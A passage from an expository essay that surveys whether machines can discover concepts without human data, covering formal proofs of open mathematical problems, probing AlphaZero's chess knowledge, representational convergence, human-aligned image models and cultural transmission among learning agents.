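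Mathlib also limits what AlphaProof can attempt. Hubert and colleagues had to add some definitions and about 100 elementary theorems, and they gave the Olympiad's geometry problem to another system because the library did not cover that kind of geometry well enough.

### AlphaGeometry

The first AlphaGeometry, which DeepMind presented in January 2024, used no human proofs. It generated random diagrams of points, lines and circles, and a deduction program worked out everything that followed from each one. The system then picked a conclusion and worked backward to find which parts of the diagram its proof needed. Sometimes the proof used a point that wasn't part of the conclusion. A language model trained on about 100 million of the generated proofs learned to suggest such extra points.

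For example, to prove that a triangle with two equal sides also has two equal angles, it helps to draw a line from the midpoint of the third side to the opposite corner. The line splits the triangle into two smaller ones with the same three side lengths, so their angles match. Finding the extra point is the creative part, and the deduction program can do the rest.

AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 past Olympiad problems. The deduction program solved 14 of them without the language model, using geometry rules that people had written. People had also designed the language for describing the diagrams. Like AlphaGo Zero, AlphaGeometry had human rules but no human examples.

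It could make up its own problems because this language is so narrow that a random diagram usually contains something true that isn't obvious. A random statement in the language of all mathematics is much more likely to be trivial, false or pointless, so AlphaProof needed a million human problems to start from.

### Open problems in 2026

Competition problems have known solutions, and early claims that AI had solved open problems were unreliable. In October 2025 OpenAI researchers announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by Paul Erdős. As The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports, the model had only found published solutions that the keeper of a list of Erdős problems had missed. A proof assistant would not have caught the mistake, because it checks only whether a proof is correct.

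The claims of 2026 are much more substantial. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that a model had disproved a central conjecture about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, a question Erdős asked in 1946. In September, OpenAI claimed to have solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which is whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. On October 6, it released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems.

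*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 open problems. OpenAI claims that the model completely solved 63 per cent of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27 per cent. About 42 per cent of the main results came with a complete Lean proof. A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in one and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

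Even with a complete Lean proof, people still have to check that the formal statement matches the claim in the paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) describes a study led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge, which found that the Lean code for the Navier–Stokes result did not match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

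One of the strongest October results concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, states that all the zeros that matter have real part 1/2. Mathematicians knew that the real parts of these zeros lie between 0 and 1, but had ruled out only a narrowing sliver of this strip. The model proved that no zero has real part above 7/8. Others reran the Lean check successfully, and Leech and colleagues think the formal statement leaves little room for trickery because it is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's own definition of the function.

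The October result limits the error in the standard estimate of the number of primes below x to roughly x^(7/8), while the Riemann hypothesis would limit it to roughly x^(1/2). For x equal to a trillion, these limits are about 32 billion and one million. The actual error is 38,262, out of some 37.6 billion primes, according to Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026). At that size the result barely restricts the count, but it becomes much more informative for larger numbers.

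About six weeks later, on November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the full hypothesis, written in 17 million lines of Lean, that he had found with the language model Claude. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had checked, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Several proof checkers written by different people accepted the proof. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) adds that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, found that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms.

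This is far better evidence than exists for most of the October manuscripts, and better than OpenAI has offered for its October 26 claim about Yang–Mills theory, the mathematical framework behind much of particle physics. Hindustan Times reports that the company is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists examines it.

### New concepts or new combinations

The October manuscripts build heavily on human work. Toyo Keizai's *研究活動はAIに奪われるのか､それとも加速するのか* reports that 37 of them cite the geometer Osamu Fujino, 120 times in all. The paper on the zeta function proves a new *sieve*, a technique for counting what remains after excluding certain numbers, but describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

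Another manuscript is about whether an algorithm can decide if any given equation has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians had been stuck because nobody could define the whole numbers within the fractions in the required way. According to the manuscript, the model's proof doesn't need such a definition. That would be a change of strategy, but the proof relies on two other results from the same release that nobody has confirmed.

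Alpöge's proof also builds on earlier work. Its starting point, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, is Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. One of Stepanov's tools doesn't work for whole numbers, so the new proof replaces it with a long chain of *theta lifts*, an established way of turning one kind of highly symmetric function into another. Press accounts of Alpöge's note differ about who did what. Hindustan Times credits him with finding the substitute and Claude with working out how long the chain had to be, while Freedom Bunker credits Claude with the chain itself.

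According to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), the mathematician Ana Caraiani called the proof largely a victory for human mathematics because it rests on structures that people created. It does rest on them, but so would a proof by a person, and people also make many of their discoveries by combining old ideas in new ways. The proof's reliance on those structures therefore doesn't show how original the new step was.

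It may be too early to judge. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Fields medalist James Maynard says no human yet fully understands the proof. Alpöge admits that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out. The proof's 17 million lines may contain a concept that mathematicians will later find useful, but the parts people have understood so far look more like new combinations of existing concepts.

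The choice of problems favours this outcome, since people posed them using concepts they already had. The problems OpenAI's model failed to solve could be more informative, because existing concepts may not be enough for some of them. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Sutherland wants the company to publish them. OpenAI hasn't released the model either, so outsiders can't find out how much its ability depends on the human proofs it learned from.

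### A mathematics without human definitions

Hubert and colleagues acknowledge that AlphaProof worked within a fixed library of concepts. Research mathematics also requires *theory building*, which adds new concepts to the library. They regard a machine's sense of what is interesting or beautiful as an open question.

If a program had Lean's logic and axioms but no Mathlib, and earned a reward for every new theorem, it could collect rewards forever by proving sums of larger and larger numbers. Lean would accept every sum, so the program would need some other way to tell which theorems are worth having.

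AlphaProof's training includes a measure of "interestingness". A problem counts as interesting if the program has rarely tried it or solves it only some of the time. This is a good way to choose practice problems, but a pointless puzzle of the right difficulty scores as high as a deep theorem.

A better measure might be how much a theorem or definition shortens other proofs. If a theorem takes 200 lines to prove and saves five lines in each of 1,000 other proofs, it saves 4,800 lines overall. A program could calculate this without human help. A program that chose its concepts this way would probably rediscover prime numbers, because they simplify so many questions about division, much as AlphaGo Zero rediscovered standard corner sequences. It might also divide up other fields in ways that no mathematician would recognise.

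It is hard to decide which 1,000 proofs to count. If they come from Mathlib, the program still relies on human taste. If the program writes its own, it could prove a thousand worthless theorems that make a worthless definition look valuable. Lenat's program AM had rules for judging which concepts were interesting, but Lenat wrote those rules himself, and AM still stalled.

One could instead value theorems for their uses outside mathematics, such as predicting measurements or speeding up software. This would give the program an independent standard but miss much of what mathematicians care about. The Riemann hypothesis, for instance, has no immediate practical use, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*.

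Machines may already be choosing some of the questions. Infobae reports that several mathematicians doubt anyone at OpenAI thought of certain problems in the October release, because the problems were so specialised or went against what experts believed. They suspect the model posed these problems itself, and OpenAI did not answer when a magazine asked. Leech and colleagues also say the release includes claimed proofs of 90 of the "top 500" open problems in mathematics, on a list that reflects the judgement of AI systems. If those systems are language models, they probably learned much of how to rank problems from human writing, so the list is weak evidence of which problems a machine would rank highly without it.

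Lean doesn't need human concepts, since it can check a proof full of definitions that a machine invented. If the theorem is stated in familiar terms, people can trust and use the result without following the argument. Dongryul Kim, a number theorist, told the Financial Times that OpenAI's October proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a major problem in geometry, had simplified his own work, although he didn't know whether anyone understood it. That proof still awaits verification, but Kim knows what it is meant to prove. If the theorem were about objects that only the program had defined, Lean could still confirm it, but Kim would have to work through the program's definitions before he could tell whether it was relevant to his research.

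## Chess concepts and image models: do machines share human concepts, and does it help?

A mathematician can read the definitions in a Lean proof, but a neural network stores any concepts it has as unlabelled numbers, so researchers have to find them before they can compare them with ours. AlphaZero is a good test case because it learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. If AlphaZero has human concepts, then a machine can develop them without learning them from people. Whether sharing human concepts improves a machine's performance is a separate question, and most of the evidence on it comes from image classifiers.

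### Reading a concept from a network

For each chess position, every layer of AlphaZero's network produces a long list of numbers called *activations*. *Probing* tests whether a simple formula can recover a concept from them. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, count as a concept any rule that assigns a number to a position, for instance 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. Their probe estimates this number as

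g(z) = w·z + b.

Here z is the list of activations, w is a list of weights, w·z is the sum of each activation times its weight, and b is a constant. For yes-or-no concepts, a further step turns the result into a probability. Training adjusts w and b to reduce the probe's errors, with a penalty that favours using few activations. It leaves AlphaZero unchanged. The formula has to be simple because a powerful probe could compute the answer from the position by itself, regardless of what AlphaZero had learned.

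McGrath and colleagues programmed 116 concepts and took others from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine that contains a lot of human chess knowledge. They trained the probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested them on others. They did this for each layer of the network at different points in its million steps of training. To check whether AlphaZero's training had added anything, they compared the results with those of probes on the bare board and on an untrained network.

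The probes detected many concepts poorly until about 32,000 training steps, when their scores began to climb steeply. The team also tried to predict AlphaZero's evaluation of a position from a few concepts, to see which ones mattered to that evaluation. Material (the total value of the pieces) and space began to contribute after 2,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility contributed only after 8,000 steps, and much more from 32,000. When the team used only the number of each kind of piece, the weights after 128,000 steps came close to the values that beginners learn, such as nine pawns for a queen.

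Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, looked at games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training without having seen these results. The version from 32,000 steps won all 100 games against the one from 16,000, which he attributed to its more accurate valuation of the pieces. He thought the next improvement was mainly in king safety. People learn chess in roughly the same order. In Go, however, AlphaGo Zero learned ladders surprisingly late, while people learn them early.

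It is good evidence that a learner can reach human concepts without human examples, though perhaps we should have expected it in this case. A queen is worth more than a knight because of how the two pieces move, so any strong player has to learn something like their relative value.

But a network doesn't necessarily use every concept that a probe can find in it. The probes could read Stockfish's measure of piece imbalance from AlphaZero's early layers but not from its last one, and the measure had almost no influence on AlphaZero's evaluation. Success on ordinary positions also doesn't show that the network has the concept in general. A probe might show that KataGo counts liberties correctly in nearly every position from human games, without revealing its trouble with ring-shaped groups.

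Probes also find only the concepts that researchers choose to test for. When McGrath and colleagues used an algorithm to find patterns without specifying concepts first, they could not explain most of the patterns in AlphaZero's later layers. Stockfish's measure of threats became easier to read from AlphaZero's network as it improved, then harder. AlphaZero may have learned something close to the human concept and later replaced it with something better.

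AlphaZero's openings also developed differently from humans'. An untrained network gives the 20 legal first moves in chess nearly equal probabilities, so its uncertainty is about 4.32 bits (log₂ 20). After training, this fell to 2.86 bits, about the same as choosing evenly among seven moves. In recorded human games, uncertainty rose from 0.33 bits between 1400 and 1800, when nearly everybody moved the king's pawn, to 1.87 bits at the end of the twentieth century. McGrath and colleagues caution that the human records come mostly from fairly good players, while AlphaZero's include its games as a beginner.

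Separate training runs did not always favour the same moves either. In the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, Black has two replies that many experts consider equally good. Two of four runs gave one reply a probability of more than 85 per cent, and the other two gave the alternative about 90 per cent. Such differences do no harm in chess, where players don't have to match their opponent's choices, but two DORAs with different habits of this kind couldn't cooperate in Diplomacy.

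### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked for concepts that people *don't* have, so it started from the program's own choices rather than a list of human concepts. AlphaZero's search compares the line of play it chooses with others it rates lower. The team looked for a list of weights v, with as few nonzero as possible, for which the sum v·z is higher along the chosen line than along the lower-rated ones at every step. If AlphaZero chooses a line because that line increases some quantity, v·z should roughly measure that quantity.

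This produced many candidates, most of them useless or already familiar. To test whether a concept was teachable, the team took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the final one, trained it on positions that illustrated the concept, and tested it on new ones. The concept passed if the early version learned more from these positions than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. To test whether a concept was novel, the team checked whether they could rebuild v more accurately from activations typical of AlphaZero's games than from activations typical of human games. Together, the two tests removed about 98 per cent of the candidates.

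The novelty filter is the weaker of the two. All the activations come from AlphaZero's network, which trained on AlphaZero's games and may represent that style of play in more detail than human play. A concept could pass the filter because it is rare in human games, even if a grandmaster would recognise it at once.

Schut and colleagues therefore tested the concepts on four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, and finally solved new ones. Nobody told them what the concepts were.

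| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the grandmasters went from solving 25 per cent of the puzzles to 47 per cent. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved White's bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moves the bishop further, provokes Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreats to the square the grandmaster chose. The pawn's advance weakens Black's king, which justifies the apparent waste of time. White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a bad trade, and come out ahead. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster solved none of four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

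The study is small, which Schut and colleagues stress by calling it a proof of concept. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, fell on two and stayed the same on three. They report that the average improvement is statistically significant, but if each of the ten scores that changed had been equally likely to rise or fall, at least eight would have risen about 5 per cent of the time. The team divided the puzzles at random, so the later ones may also have been easier by chance.

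A more serious problem is that no grandmaster studied random positions from AlphaZero's games for comparison, though the early version of the program had. The study therefore can't rule out that the players learned only to look for stranger moves than usual. Schut and colleagues think this is less likely with grandmasters, who search for hidden ideas all the time. The scores also measure agreement with AlphaZero rather than improvement at chess, because a solution counted as correct if it matched the program's.

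Even if the players learned what AlphaZero knows, it is unclear how alien that knowledge was. Provoking a weakness is an old idea in chess, and so is sacrificing a queen. One grandmaster called a plan based on the same concept useful but "not natural". Schut and colleagues suggest that people are too quick to assume which ideas belong in which positions. Recent proofs in mathematics give a similar impression.

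### How a machine's discovery spreads

If people can learn what a machine has discovered, the discovery can become part of human culture and outlast the machine. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, tested this with 1,155 people. Each player made ten moves through a network of linked positions, gaining or losing points with every move. Players who always took the best immediate reward could earn at most 2,000 points, while those who accepted three losses of 50 could reach a region where every move earned 400, for a total of up to 2,650.

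The players formed 30 populations, each with five generations of eight. In half the populations, three of the first eight players were programs trained on the game by reinforcement learning in about five minutes. From the second generation on, each person saw the average scores of five earlier players, chose one to learn from, and watched how that player solved four networks. People knew that some players might be machines, but they didn't know which ones.

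In the 15 populations without machines, one person out of 600 discovered the better strategy. In nine of the 15 mixed populations, the strategy survived to the last generation, three generations after the last people who could have copied a machine directly, and in the other six it died out earlier. In each later generation of the mixed populations, between 30 and 50 per cent of people wrote that one should accept losses, which means many of them had understood the idea as well as copied the moves.

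Brinkmann and colleagues conclude that a machine's discovery lasts if people would rarely find it themselves, can learn it from others, and can see that it works. They had designed the game to meet these conditions. In pilot versions, people found easy strategies without help and couldn't learn strategies that needed long, exact sequences of moves. The scores also made it obvious whom to copy, but real discoveries seldom come with a score. In a simulation where learners chose their teachers at random, the machines made no difference.

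The winning strategy can be stated in one English sentence and uses only concepts the players already had. So the experiment is good evidence that a machine can add to human knowledge, but it doesn't show that people can adopt a concept they have no words for. Brinkmann and colleagues cite AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, as an example of superhuman performance that has not yet given scientists any new intuition.

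### Would every good learner find the same concepts?

AlphaZero reached some human concepts because the rules of chess make them useful. The AI researcher John Wentworth has argued that something similar is true of the world in general, an idea known as the *natural abstractions* hypothesis. A litre of gas contains far too many molecules to track, but most of what matters about them at a distance depends on a few quantities, such as temperature and pressure. Wentworth expects much of the world to work like this, with only a small summary of the details mattering far away. A person or machine with limited memory would then do best to learn that summary.

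The argument is very plausible for gases, where we know the summary from physics. It is less convincing for "an acceptable side effect", because what counts as one depends on what patients care about as well as on what drugs do. The useful summary also depends on what one has to predict, so a cook and a botanist can classify plants differently without either being wrong.

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that as neural networks become more capable, their internal representations become more alike, even if they learned from different data or kinds of data, because all of them approach "a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's idea of a true reality behind appearances.

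The evidence comes from comparing which items different networks represent as similar. Suppose one network processes 1,000 pictures and another processes their captions. For each item, researchers list the ten others that each network represents most similarly. If the two lists share three items on average, the networks score 0.3, while unrelated networks would score about 0.01. These scores rise as the networks get better.

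Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, object that some measures of similarity also rise for reasons unrelated to shared knowledge. For example, researchers often compare many pairs of layers and report the best match, which gives deeper networks more chances of a high score. As *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) explains, Gröger and colleagues estimated how high the scores would be by chance and corrected for this. The upward trend in measures of overall structure then largely disappeared. The trend in measures of which items are neighbours remained, but the distances between items did not become more alike across networks. Two networks might both place dogs next to wolves and trout next to salmon, but place dogs at very different distances from trout.

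The correction is disputed. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show that correcting the best score over many layers can itself remove the trend in overall structure. They conclude that nobody yet knows whether networks converge on more than which items are neighbours.

*Universal dimensions of visual representation* (Chen and Bonner, 2025) provides some of the best evidence in favour. Chen and Bonner compared hundreds of thousands of dimensions from image networks with different designs, tasks and training data, and found a set that very different networks share. These shared dimensions also best matched people's brain scans. Fewer than ten per network were enough to preserve most of its similarity to the brain.

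*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports much less encouraging results for language models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. On a scale where 1 means identical structure, untrained models scored 0.864 and trained ones 0.612, so training made them less alike. The trained models were also most similar on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. The first result is weaker evidence against the hypothesis than it seems, because untrained networks of similar design will transform their input in similar ways, and the hypothesis is about what happens as trained networks improve. But it shows that two networks can get a high similarity score without having learned anything about the world.

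Even clear convergence would not show what caused it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues against inferring a single underlying reality from similar representations, and the most obvious alternative explanation here is that the networks all learned from data made by people. People wrote the text that language models learn from. Photographs are human data too, because people chose what to photograph and, in many datasets, labelled the images. McGrath and colleagues noted that the networks in which others had found human concepts had all learned from this kind of data.

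AlphaZero avoids the problem, but it is only one program for one game, and people invented that game's rules. A better test would compare ordinary image networks with networks trained on recordings that no person had selected, such as footage from cameras on unattended robots. If both learned the same concepts, human data would be a much less likely explanation.

### Teaching image models what people find similar

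Image models trained on human photographs and labels can still group things in ways that people would find odd. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) asked people to pick the odd one out of three pictures. When the pictures came from broadly different categories, a standard image classifier agreed with the majority of people on only 36 per cent of the triplets, where guessing would give 33 per cent. The best of the other models reached 57 per cent. One classifier represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits, apparently because of texture, colour or background.

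The classifiers were very good at recognising that two pictures belonged to the same category and a third did not. They were trained to do this, and nothing in the training required them to learn that a lizard has more in common with a fish than with a fern. This result also counts against any simple version of the convergence hypotheses, because the models were good at their task and had plenty of human data.

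To correct this, Muttenthaler and colleagues used 4.7 million odd-one-out choices that 12,340 people had made about pictures of 1,854 objects. They adjusted one image model, the teacher, until its similarity scores predicted these choices, including how unsure people were. They then used the teacher to label ten million new triplets of photographs and trained other models to match those labels. This let them turn a modest amount of human data into far more training examples than people could have labelled.

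Afterwards the models agreed with the majority on 66 to 69 per cent of the coarse triplets, compared with 62 per cent agreement among people. The models can score higher because one person's choice predicts the majority choice less reliably than a good average of many people's choices does.

The models also became better at other tasks. One was *few-shot learning*, in which a model learns a category from very few examples. Muttenthaler and colleagues tested this with one labelled picture per category on ten datasets, which included birds, flowers and scenes, and accuracy improved in 32 of 40 cases. One model did 2.7 times as well as before at telling pet breeds apart. Accuracy also rose when the test pictures came from different subgroups than the training pictures. On photographs that image models usually misclassify but people don't, it rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

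This would help because a model that represents lizards as similar to ferns will misclassify plants as animals if its only example of an animal is a picture of a lizard. The result clearly supports the efficiency claim, since a little more human knowledge improved models that had already trained extensively. But people chose the categories in the tests, which gives an advantage to a model that organises pictures as people do. The model might have no advantage on a task that people had not defined. Muttenthaler and colleagues themselves warn that human judgement has flaws and varies between cultures, so perfect agreement with it may not be desirable.

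### When disagreement helps

A model may also do well by being very unlike people. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, derived this from a model of teaching. Imagine that Alice sees a new object and can describe it to Bob only by answering questions such as "is it more like a cat than like a car?" Each answer carries one bit. If Bob sees similarities differently, some answers will be wrong from his point of view. When this happens with probability ε, the useful information in each answer is

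C = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε).

If they always agree, C is 1. If they disagree one time in ten, C is about 0.53 and Bob needs nearly twice as many answers. If they disagree three times in ten, he needs more than eight times as many, and at five in ten he learns nothing. But if they disagree nine times in ten, C is 0.53 again, because Bob can reverse everything Alice tells him.

Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared 491 image models with more than 425,000 human judgements of similarity. The models that agreed most with people were the best at learning from few examples, and those that agreed least did better than those in the middle. The pattern was the same in tests on unusual pictures. The table gives the average accuracy of the five models in each group.

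| Agreement with people | Photographs that fool most models | Paintings, toys and other renditions | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 59.9% | 61.6% | 48.1% |
| Middle | 10.3% | 39.2% | 26.9% |
| Lowest | 30.9% | 51.3% | 38.1% |

The results fit the predicted U shape, but the theory probably doesn't explain why. In the theory, models learn worst when they agree with people half the time, as they would by chance, and disagreement helps only if a model's judgements are regularly the opposite of people's. A model that organises pictures in its own way would be near the worst case. Sucholutsky and Griffiths put the bottom of the U at the average model's level of agreement, not at 50 per cent, so their test doesn't show that the least human-like models reverse human judgements. The models' design may explain part of the pattern. For example, every BEiT model agreed very little with people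 and learned well from few examples.

Across all 491 models, how closely a model agreed with people predicted about a fifth of the variation in how well it learned from one example. The relationship was weaker for pictures of clothing and weaker still for handwritten digits, which look least like the photographs that people had judged. Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that human-like representations are often sufficient for learning well from little data but not necessary.

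They also expect such representations to be useless in fields where people's intuitions are poor, such as protein folding and drug design, because a model there should match the laws that govern the system rather than the intuitions of the people who study it. This limits the efficiency claim. A machine that searches for new drugs might do best to use people's experimental results but not their sense of which molecules look alike.

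### Words for concepts that people lack

A machine that organises its field differently from people will be harder to talk to. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that people will need new words, some for human concepts that machines get wrong and others for machine concepts that people lack. When researchers find part of a network that responds to happy and angry sentences and call it a "sentiment" neuron, they tend to assume that it matches their own concept of sentiment, and a new name would remind them to check.

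Hewitt and colleagues argue that the gap between human and machine concepts may narrow while machines are catching up with people but should widen once machines surpass them, since we don't have concepts for things we can't yet do. Some people instead expect the problem to go away, because larger models keep getting better at human tasks. Others think a long description in ordinary English would be enough. It might be, but a short word is easier to use, and people could hardly discuss architecture if they had to describe a house every time they mentioned one. A short word can also combine with others, as in "houseboat".

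Hewitt and colleagues add a new word to a language model's vocabulary and train only the list of numbers that represents it. The rest of the model stays the same, so without the new word it behaves exactly as before. They trained one word to mean roughly "make sure the answer has this length", using pairs of answers in which one had the requested length and the other didn't. In their test, Google's model Gemma never met the requested lengths when they used the English word "ensure", but often did when they used the new word.

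Another word stood for variety. When asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, Gemma nearly always answered 5 or 7, and 100 guesses had only about a 20 per cent chance of including the right number. Ten random guesses have a 69 per cent chance. With the new word, Gemma's guesses varied much more.

Both of these words convey a human concept to the machine, and only one experiment went in the other direction. The team had Gemma score its own answers and trained a word to mean "good" by Gemma's standards. Asked for an extremely good recipe for tiramisu, Gemma wrote an effusive one, and asked for one that was extremely *not* good, it refused to give a recipe. Gemma gave the "good" answers 3.8 out of 5 on average and the others 3.2. The word does seem to capture something about Gemma's preferences, but people had to read the answers to find out what, and they could easily describe it in English.

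These experiments show that new words can help people control a model, but they are weak evidence that people need new words to understand one. The chess study supports that claim better, because Schut and colleagues tried to describe the concept behind the bishop's detour in ordinary chess terms and admitted that their description might not fully capture it. However, the players in that study learned from examples and had no name for what they were learning.

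## Populations of agents that start without human culture

Grandmasters have learned from AlphaZero, and in the experiment by Brinkmann and colleagues, people passed on a strategy that a machine had found. Machines could also pass their discoveries to other machines. If they kept doing so, they might build up a culture of their own, and advanced AI could then rely on that accumulated knowledge instead of ours. DeepMind researchers suggested in *Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments* (2022) that *agents*, programs that act in some environment, be given the ability to pass on knowledge, so that later "generations" could become more intelligent.

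### Learning to follow a demonstrator

Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023), in *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, used reinforcement learning to produce an agent that learns from others. The agent moves around a simulated landscape containing several coloured spheres. It gains a point for each sphere it enters in the right order, which is a repeating cycle, and loses a point for each wrong one. The order changes from game to game, and nobody tells the agent what it is. Five spheres have 24 possible circular orders, and the reverse of the right order also counts, so a randomly chosen order is right one time in twelve.

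During training, the agent shared the landscape with a demonstrator, a hand-written program that knew the order. The demonstrator came and went at random, so the agent earned more if it remembered the route. The agent got no direct reward for copying.

To measure how much the agent learned from the demonstrator, the team calculated

½ · (F − S)/E + ½ · (H − S)/E.

E is the demonstrator's score. F is the agent's score when the demonstrator stays for the whole game, H is its score when the demonstrator leaves halfway, and S is its score alone. On this measure, an agent that ignores the demonstrator gets about 0. An agent that follows perfectly but forgets everything once the demonstrator leaves gets 0.75, because F equals E, H is half of E and S is 0. An agent that follows perfectly and remembers what it was shown gets close to 1.

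An agent that never saw a demonstrator learned to avoid the spheres and scored nothing. In a small world with four spheres, an agent with a demonstrator first learned to follow the demonstrator and then to remember what it had done. The agent then began to work out the order of the spheres by itself, trying them and noticing which ones gave a reward. It eventually scored higher than the demonstrator, which wasted time going to the centre of every sphere when touching the edge was enough. As in StarCraft, demonstrations got the agent past a stage where blind exploration fails, and practice then improved it a little further.

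In 1,000 trials, every complete circuit the agent made went in the direction the demonstrator had shown. When the demonstrator showed a wrong order, the agent copied that too and kept repeating it after the demonstrator had left. Its demonstrators in training had almost always been right, so it had never needed to tell right demonstrations from wrong ones. A population of such agents would pass on mistakes just as reliably as discoveries.

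The designers also gave the agent a memory and an extra training task, predicting where the other player was. The agent scored zero if either was missing. They made the worlds harder or easier as the agent improved, and it needed this to cope with complicated ones. The training used no recordings of people, but people had programmed the demonstrator and let it see the correct order. The team also tested the agent with a human demonstrator, which *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), an earlier version of the paper, describes as a recording of a team member who knew the order. On the easiest of these tests, the agent scored 0.85 on the measure above.

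So a machine can learn to inherit knowledge without studying human examples. But the experiment had only one round of inheritance, and the knowledge came from a program that already had it.

### Generations against a single lifetime

*Artificial Generational Intelligence* (Cook, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether knowledge would build up over several generations of agents. It compared the last of G generations, each trained for T steps, with a single agent trained for G × T steps. If learning from earlier generations adds nothing, the single agent should do at least as well.

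The experiments used three tasks. In the first, the agent predicts the digits of a hidden sequence, gaining a point for each correct digit and losing one for each mistake. In the second, it visits goals in a hidden order on a 7-by-7 grid, seeing only the nine squares in front of it. The third is a version of the travelling salesperson problem, in which the agent looks for a short route through a set of cities without seeing all of their locations.

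In one version of the experiment, every generation starts with random weights and trains alongside the best agent of the previous generation. The chance of seeing this older agent falls steadily from 1 to 0, so the new agent finishes training without it. On the digit task, agents that had inherited just once beat a single agent trained for as long as five generations. On the travelling salesperson problem, this took two generations, and later generations improved much less. On the grid, the generations also beat a single agent with the same amount of training.

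But inheritance may not explain all of this. A network that trains for a long time tends to settle too early on whatever it learned first, and a new generation avoids this by starting afresh. When Cook and colleagues reset the last two layers of a single agent's network, the agent also improved, without any culture. Combining resets with inheritance gave the best results, so inheritance did help, but comparing it with an ordinary single lifetime exaggerates its effect.

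In the other version, the network's weights stay fixed and the agent learns only by updating its memory over several attempts at an unfamiliar task. To prepare agents for this, the team trained them beside an "oracle" that could see the whole task but made deliberate errors. On the digit task, later generations did better than the oracle. An oracle that was too accurate made the agents worse, apparently because they relied on it and explored too little. When the oracle was too random, they didn't learn to use what others showed them. Training with demonstrators that sometimes make mistakes might therefore reduce the blind copying that Bhoopchand and colleagues saw, because it gives agents a reason to check what they are shown.

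The researchers also chose the best agent of each generation for the next to learn from, whereas Henrich's model assumes that learners can identify the most skilled person themselves. This selection may have made the comparison a little unfair, because the experience of the rejected agents doesn't seem to count towards the G × T steps.

Still, the version that starts from random weights is a real but tiny cumulative culture with no human examples in it. Its main weakness as evidence is that people chose the task and how to score it, and every generation worked on the same problem. Human culture has also produced new problems and the concepts needed to state them.

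### Invented languages

Cook's agents learned by watching, which works for routes but not for facts that nobody can see, such as which plant will make you ill next month. People share such facts through language, and researchers have studied what kind of language agents invent when they need one.

In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017) gave two agents a guessing game. The answerer sees one of 64 objects, which vary in colour, style and shape, with four options for each. The questioner can't see the object but knows which two properties it has to report, such as colour and shape. Each agent sends one symbol per round for two rounds, and the symbols mean nothing at the start. Both agents get 1 point if the report is right and lose 10 if it is wrong. The agents practised on 80 per cent of the objects, and the researchers tested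 them on the rest.

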